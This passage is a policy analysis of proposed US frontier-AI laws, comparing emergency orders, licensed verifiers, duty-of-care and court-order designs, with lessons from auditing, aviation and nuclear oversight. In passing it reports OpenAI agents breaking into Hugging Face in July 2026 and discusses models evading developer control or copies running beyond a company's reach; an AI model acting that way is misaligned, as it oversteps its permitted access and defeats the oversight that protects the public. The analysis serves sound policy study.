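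Northfield requests a hearing on day 20, and the Secretary rules against it on day 50. The provisional order would now lapse on day 57, a week after the ruling, so the Secretary issues a final order on day 52. Northfield can finally challenge the evidence in court, 38 days after it had to stop using the model. Unless renewed, the final order ends on day 142.

Now suppose that one of Northfield's teams kept using Egret for six days after the provisional order arrived. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million per violation per day:

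- Late report: 5 days × $1 million = $5 million
- Defying the order: 6 days × $10 million = $60 million
- Total: $65 million

That is about 3 percent of Northfield's average annual revenue. If the company ignored both orders from day 14 to day 142, the maximum penalty for defying them would be 128 × $10 million, or $1.28 billion. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. These totals treat each day as one violation, so a court that counted each team's use separately could impose more.

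The order works in this example because Northfield still controls Egret. If a copy were running on someone else's computers, an order to Northfield would not stop it. The order would also bind people who knew about it and helped Northfield violate it, but not a data center that did not know what it was hosting.

One safeguard in this example does not apply to smaller developers. They have no IVO, so nobody has a duty to refer their models to the Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review their incident reports but would not have to act on them. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no general power to demand documents about an incident.

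### Benefits against risks

An IVO would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 20,000 people, which is an expected loss of 20 lives a year. The model would pass if it also sped up medical research enough to save 100 lives a year.

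If the chance of an attack is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is 200 lives and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of attack that has never happened. The benefits are also uncertain. The bill does not say which ones count, and a developer might want to include its own profits.

The test is also too lenient on very useful models. Suppose a cheap filter would halve the risk of an attack in the first case, saving ten lives a year on average. The developer would not have to add it, because the model already passes. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to reduce the remaining risk wherever they can do so at reasonable cost.

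Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a different objection, that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves. That is not quite right for the largest companies, because an IVO would judge the result. But they would still decide whether to release a model, and would not need the IVO's approval first.

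The sponsors could argue that the comparison is more realistic than requiring zero catastrophic risk, which might rule out every highly capable model. The comparison would also require someone outside the company to write down an estimate, which other experts could criticize if enough of it were left unredacted.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. King, who otherwise admires the bill, thinks the ban on lowering them is a mistake. If better algorithms let a developer use only 5 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as those the law covers, the model would fall outside the law, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against it either, because those orders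 apply only to frontier models.

The bill instructs the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best capture developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But an Under Secretary who concluded that a lower threshold was right could not adopt it.

King also objects to requiring developers to cross both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A research company could spend $12 billion on AI, earn nothing and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework, an audit or an IVO. King would move a company into the top tier if it crossed either threshold. He would also let a model qualify through high scores on tests that the Commerce Department chooses.

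Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the thresholds by saying that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone. That is a good reason to let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds as computation gets cheaper. A ban on lowering them protects small companies from an agency expanding its reach, but it protects them even if they build something dangerous. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds only for models that show dangerous abilities in tests.

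### Verifiers and their clients

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO, which creates the same pressure to be lenient as the September accord. Only a few companies would be in this tier, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. King expects competition to reward good work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but competition could also reward leniency.

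Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* that the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill supports this claim because an IVO could lose its license and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check its findings. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

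The bill weakens another form of accountability by shielding licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, not just carelessness. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But Congress could cap their liability instead of removing nearly all of it.

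The bill bans payment that depends on the results of a compliance audit, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. A stricter system would have developers pay into a common fund and let the Commerce Department assign the IVOs. Developers would have less influence over their verifiers, but the department, whose leadership presidents can change, would have more.

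The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The bill funds the office only through registration fees, which cover the cost of the registry. An underfunded office would struggle to notice when an IVO was too lenient. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI as well. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for it, but the July bill does not mention it.

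### What the states would lose

The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children from it and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could request federal incident reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules.

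The meaning of "new" is unclear. King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, which could leave existing ones in place. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which governors have already signed. The clause also bars states from enforcing such obligations, not just from adopting them. A court would probably have to settle the matter unless Congress rewrote the clause.

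ARI's most practical complaint is about timing. The override would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one was licensed. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and another three months to license the first IVO, that deadline would fall about 21 months after the bill became law, and Illinois could not require its own audits in the meantime.

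The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. This would add little burden for developers, since the largest ones already comply with California's law. It would also protect the public if a lawsuit delayed the federal rules.

ARI also fears that courts could apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers, and the wording gives some support to that fear. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", but doesn't require the model to be a frontier model or the incident to be catastrophic. If a state required the maker of a hospital triage model to report dangerous errors, the federal law might block that requirement even though the model was far too small to trigger any federal reporting duty. The heading of that part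 refers to "frontier AI", which could persuade a judge to read it more narrowly, but adding a few words to the clause to limit it would be safer.

Trahan answers critics of preemption by saying that she and Obernolte have already narrowed it. Her office's *ICYMI* explains that the clause now covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address. The change convinced Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft and now calls the bill "the best proposal (so far)". The sponsors have said less about why the narrower preemption should be permanent. An end date would make Congress review the federal rules before extending the limits on the states.

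### Who supports the bill

Many AI safety experts support the bill despite its flaws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", thinks it is by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. ARI welcomed the emergency power but criticized the loss of whistleblower protection. The bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but nothing in it would stop a company from firing an employee who did.

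Industry has been more guarded. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not endorse it. TechNet's members would gain a single national standard, but the largest would have to open their records to a verifier.

In a joint statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and other groups argued that federal AI legislation in general should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would not meet that standard on catastrophic risk, because states could not require stricter audits. It would come closer on workplace issues, since states could still regulate how employers use AI.

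Some House Democrats still object to preemption, but in September their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". She also argued that people could follow the government's AI safety work more easily if Commerce did it than if the national security agencies did.

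Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. On September 16, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members of both parties urged House leaders to advance AI legislation, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They did not ask for a vote on this bill in particular.

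Republican leaders were unenthusiastic. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could "self-police", and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

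## Rival proposals in Congress: a safety board, a duty of care and court orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would judge a developer's precautions, and the Commerce Secretary could halt a model. Senators have proposed giving these decisions to a review office, a safety board or government scientists, and Anthropic has circulated a draft that relies on a court. Who decides matters most when a developer and the government disagree about a test.

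Suppose government biologists test Osprey, a new model from the hypothetical developer Northfield, and conclude that it could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. Northfield's biologists disagree because they think the testers knew enough to correct mistakes that a novice would have made. Both sides may be sincere, and nobody can settle the question by letting a novice try to grow the virus.

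### The 2024 review office

In December 2024, Utah Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the office to write a test of how much a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would have run the test on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and submitted the results before releasing it. Officials would have compared the model's help with what a person could do without such a model.

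An Under Secretary could then have taken up to 90 days to review the results and banned the release if the risks were "insufficiently mitigated". Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

Northfield would have received an explanation of the ban and could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. Each could have taken another 90 days. If the office had accepted Northfield's notice on January 1 and every stage had taken the full time allowed, the ban would have come in early April, a second refusal in early July and the Secretary's answer in early October. The bill did not give Northfield a special way to challenge the ban in court. The company could probably still have sued under general administrative law, but judges would have reviewed the ban about as leniently as an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

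The power to ban covered only models that a developer wanted to offer outside the company, so it would not have applied to the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The bill also did not clearly require a developer to wait while the office reviewed its results, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

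### Warner's safety board

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote two AI safety bills in 2026. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes the July version, which would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, which a large developer might accept as a business expense.

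The text published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. Because the definition does not depend on training computation, it would cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train. However, Northfield and the government might first argue about whether Osprey was a frontier model.

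Warner's September bill, written with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, relies more on a civilian body, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give access to their models 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in the most serious cases. The July bill offered only a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

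Under such a board, Northfield would be arguing with the body that wrote the standard. In court, it would normally need more than a plausible case from its own scientists. If the testers reported the problem with Osprey on day 40, Northfield would also have only five days to repeat the experiment with less-trained people before its planned launch.

On September 29, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He was negotiating a different AI safety bill in the committee, which Warner's shortcut would have bypassed. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

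### The Senate leaders' duty of care

Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized the terms that Senate aides and others had described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

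A duty of care sets a goal for a company and leaves the method to its engineers. This suits a technology that changes every few months, because Congress does not have to choose the safeguards. But Northfield could sincerely aim to prevent a biological attack and still release Osprey, because it thinks the government's test was wrong. The duty would have little effect unless someone decided what a careful developer would have done.

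If the government blocked Osprey, Northfield could sue, but its chances of winning would depend on details that the senators had not made public. If the case took a year and the block stayed in place throughout, Osprey would probably be obsolete by the time Northfield won, so the company would have a strong reason to settle. If a judge suspended the block and Northfield then released the model's weights, the government could not recall them even if it won the case.

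The main dispute in the talks was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The results would be the central evidence in any lawsuit. If only Northfield had tested Osprey, the government would have to build its case on the company's own data.

Thune told reporters that "guardrails there make sense to me", but he wanted a "light touch", Kight, Nichols and Santaliz reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (2026). Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks.

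On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about the legislation. The groups ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer organization, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations should be mandatory.
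- States should remain free to go further than Congress.

The senators' reported terms conflicted with the third demand. They might also have failed to meet the first, because a general duty of care could leave companies to write the detailed standards themselves.

By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The senators still disagreed about how far to go, and little time remained before the midterm elections. Cruz had already canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Trump's public opposition to new guardrails probably made compromise less attractive to Republicans.

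### Cantwell's federal testers

Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, so her views affect what the committee can pass with bipartisan support. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on October 7, contains her six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

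In the dispute over AI testing, Cantwell argues that the federal government should lead. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she would give the task to the National Laboratories and to experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. The laboratories, which the Energy Department oversees, do much of the country's nuclear weapons research.

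In the Osprey dispute, the government would then have its own test results, from scientists who know what making a weapon involves. That would strengthen its case, but might also make it harder for Northfield to contest. If the testers relied on classified knowledge of how past weapons programs failed, most of Northfield's biologists could not read the full reasoning. Congress would still have to turn Cantwell's principles into a bill and decide how a developer could challenge evidence it was not allowed to see. Congress could, for example, let a few experts with security clearances examine the evidence for the company.

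Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws with a single national statute (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the coalition had asked for nearly the opposite. A bill could satisfy both sides on testing and still fail because they disagree about preemption.

### Anthropic's draft

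On October 16 Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

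Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, the evaluators would not need a license. With registration, Commerce would know who was doing the work, but licensing would also let it reject firms that were incompetent or too close to their clients.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), to stop a model the government would have to convince a judge in Washington, D.C., that it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds match California's, but the bill covers fewer causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. California also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

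Northfield would be in a much stronger position under this draft than under the 2024 bill. It could hire an evaluator that shared its doubts about the virus experiment. Government scientists who still thought Osprey was dangerous would have to prove both that the model could help cause a catastrophe and that the catastrophe was imminent. Proving it was imminent could be very difficult unless they knew of someone planning an attack.

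In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If the draft made a court order the only way to block a model, the Commerce Department could no longer act by letter, as it did against Anthropic in June. Hashim also worried that passing a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later.

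Anthropic had asked for a fair and transparent legal process after the June order, and a hearing before a judge would provide one. The company also has a commercial interest in making such orders rare. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company said it had promoted the same proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June.

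After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The change would address one complaint but would not make it easier to stop a dangerous model, which was the critics' larger concern.

### A new agency or an office in Commerce?

The most ambitious proposal for a new agency comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes their bill, which would create a Department of AI to oversee advanced systems. It would also ban artificial superintelligence, here meaning AI far more capable than people.

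The case for a separate agency is that the Commerce Department's leaders, whose job is to promote American industry, may hesitate to block an important American product. A new agency could have safety as its only purpose and a budget that did not compete with trade promotion. But it would need time to hire scientists and write rules while developers released several generations of models. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress also could not easily protect the agency's leaders from dismissal by the president.

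Congress could instead use a department that already has the experts. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports that the program would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and that companies would pay at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply. A new agency could not realistically meet that deadline, but the Energy Department can draw on its national laboratories.

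As a practical compromise, the 2024 bill placed the review office in Commerce but required eight other agencies and bureaus, including the Energy Department and the NSA, each to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it compete with AI companies' salaries. The bill also authorized $50 million, five times what Congress gave CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year. An office with that money and staff would probably do more for safety in its first two years than a new department could. But a Commerce Secretary who wanted to help the industry could overrule it.

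### Approval before release or lawsuits afterward?

A licensing system requires a developer to get the government's permission before releasing a model, while a liability system lets the developer release it without permission but makes the developer pay for any harm the model causes. On the day Cantwell published her principles, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

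Under liability, officials do not have to know which safeguards work best, because the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to use its own knowledge of the model to choose them. Licensing can also make officials too cautious. The public will blame an examiner who approves a model that later helps a terrorist, but may never notice the patients who would have benefited from a model that the examiner delayed.

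The threat of a lawsuit is less effective at preventing catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company could buy a $100 million safeguard that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $200 billion in damage. The safeguard is worth buying, because it prevents an expected loss of $200 million. But if the company has only $50 billion to pay the victims, the safeguard saves it an expected $50 million in damages, so it would not buy the safeguard on purely financial grounds. Congress could require insurance, but insurers might refuse to cover so large a loss.

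Victims would also struggle to prove that the model caused the attack. Northfield could argue that the attackers would have found the same instructions in a textbook, and the evidence might be in conversations that nobody kept. Rules that make it easier to sue, such as requiring developers to preserve records, could help, but the lawsuit would still come after people had died.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated after the November elections, combines the two approaches. It would give government agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, like the safety levels for biological laboratories, with stronger safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences. The proposal also warns that legal protections written for makers of conventional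 weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail in military use.

Liability seems better suited to harms on an ordinary scale, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because victims can sue and companies can pay. The risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons justifies some delay to examine it before release. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that private firms could gradually take over much of that examination, but only with government approval and only if officials keep the power to act when those firms fail.

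### Judges or technical staff?

A judge cannot repeat the virus experiment, and most judges have no training in biology, so they would have to choose between two groups of experts, each with a reasonable explanation. Government scientists are better placed to judge whether the testers helped Osprey too much. But those scientists work for officials who may want to punish or protect a company, while life tenure gives federal judges more independence. The unexplained June order against Anthropic makes that independence valuable.

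In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing from the other side, and the order can normally last up to 14 days. That would be long enough to keep Osprey off the market while both sides prepared their evidence.

The test the government must meet matters more than who applies it. Under the 2024 bill, the Under Secretary needed to find only that a developer had not done enough to reduce a risk, and a judge could apply the same test. Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, which is much harder and would still be hard if government scientists made the decision.

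In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. Under any of these bills, a court would therefore decide what "imminent" or "insufficiently mitigated" means, even if Congress gave the first decision to scientists. Congress could let technical staff impose a short block and require a judge's approval to extend it. The judge could appoint an independent biologist to examine the experiment, and the government would have to explain its evidence before the block became long enough to ruin the product.

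### After the November elections

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Cruz said in September that any markup would have to take place in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on January 3, 2027. Warner's bills, Hawley's and the FRONTIER Act will all expire that day unless Congress passes them first.

New York's frontier AI law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1. If the next Congress preempts them, it will be removing duties that developers already have to meet, and developers will find it harder to call those duties unworkable.

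## What earlier US safety regulators show

Most of the oversight designs now proposed for AI have been used in other industries for decades. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, as the largest AI developers would choose and pay their IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. Nuclear utilities inspect one another, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the government approves it.

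It is hard to tell how much any of these arrangements achieved. Congress usually creates or strengthens a regulator after a disaster, when companies have their own reasons to be careful, so safety might have improved anyway.

### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work, so refusing to approve the accounts could have cost the firm that income as well as the audit fee.

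In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but made it harder for them to buy leniency. Independent directors, not executives, now choose the auditor, and the auditor cannot sell the same client most kinds of consulting. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board.

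PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits that failed rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025). The share fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

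A failed audit rarely means that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade association, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The inspectors also do not choose a representative sample. Even so, twenty years after Enron, they found that the biggest firms had signed off without enough evidence in about a quarter of the audits they examined.

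The best evidence that audit inspections help is how investors reacted to company profits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied inspections that reached different auditors and companies at different times. Once inspections had begun, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The main doubt is that other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, such as the requirement that chief executives certify the accounts, took effect in the same period and could explain some of the change, though the staggered timing of inspections reduces this problem.

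The improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, estimates the odds that it happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends pointed to a failure rate of 14 to 17 percent. Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. Under President Trump, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 percent, told CFO Dive that it had been "very focused on improvements".

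Kramer concedes that the case against the regulator is speculative. A change in which audits the inspectors chose could also explain part of the drop, since the PCAOB warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that results are not necessarily comparable over time. But outsiders cannot tell whether the industry improved or the inspector became more lenient, and they would have the same problem if every IVO report on a frontier developer suddenly turned favorable.

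The clearest evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the payment method may not explain the whole effect.

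The Gujarat results support paying AI verifiers from a common fund, though measuring chimney smoke is much simpler than judging a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors rigorous outside assessment of AI companies and draws on the history of aviation and food safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more wary, comparing developers that fund their own evaluators with the banks and companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

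### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking for it. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but they have a conflict of interest because the manufacturer pays them.

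The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The plane had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. False readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators for the House majority blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) cites "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system. According to a passage that Good Morning America quoted, it wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. The Transportation Department's inspector general also faulted the FAA in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

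An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation. It warned that radical changes could jeopardize the safety gains of recent decades, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee and critics of delegation can both be right, because delegation had worked for a long time but depends on the manufacturer to tell the regulator which parts are new and dangerous. A frontier developer could mislead a reviewer in the same way, by describing a model with a new ability as a routine update.

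In 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. The FAA now approves those employees, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work can be fined. The internal teams that six AI companies promised under the September accord have no such protection, because they answer only to their employers.

Aviation also has an investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose fines or write rules. Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to hide what they know. Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA, it can also say when the FAA was at fault. No federal body has this job for AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, much of what the public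 learned about the cause came from OpenAI's own researchers.

A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett of MIT and colleagues. The FAA was not solely responsible, because the risk also fell in countries with other regulators. Jet engines became more reliable, and pilots began to train in realistic simulators. But regulators did speed up some safety improvements. For example, after a midair collision in California in 1986, Congress told the FAA to require collision-warning equipment on airliners.

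Public confidence falls quickly after a crash. In a February 2025 AP-NORC poll, taken shortly after a collision near Washington killed 67 people, 64 percent of Americans called air travel safe, down from 71 percent a year earlier.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, US nuclear utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants, because they feared that another company's accident could ruin them all.

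INPO works through peer pressure. As of 2010, a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, inspected each site every two years. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and shared the grades with the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting, where any executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others. The industry's insurer could also see the grades and charged safer plants less.

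INPO also has a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors reported that workers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on the job. The utility did not do enough about it, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the utility's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. INPO's complaints might have achieved much less if the NRC had not been able to close the plant.

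In *Learning by Accident*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) measured safety by estimating the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage, using data on 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors. Most such outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts great stress on the equipment. The average risk was about 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than before the Three Mile Island accident, and almost 50 percent lower in 1986–91. The riskiest reactors improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest.

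This pattern is consistent with inspectors concentrating on the worst plants. But David and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement the reforms caused, or separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The NRC was also inspecting plants more often, requiring more reports and keeping some unsafe plants closed for years.

A more troubling weakness of their measure is that it can miss safety flaws. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was the other one at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted down. A frontier model could similarly do well on every available test and still have a flaw that nobody has thought to test for.

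Requiring a safety practice may also work less well than persuading companies to adopt it. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business* describes a study of more than 25,000 incident records from 1985 to 1998. Incidents fell by 12 percent after plants began making numerical estimates of what could go wrong, but by 27 percent at plants that had started before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required them. The researchers suggest that the benefits may take years to appear, or that late adopters had already copied early adopters' improvements.

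INPO remains influential. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*), and he has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. But a voluntary body is weakest with newcomers, whose habits the established companies know least about. Only one of nine companies in an Energy Department program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers.

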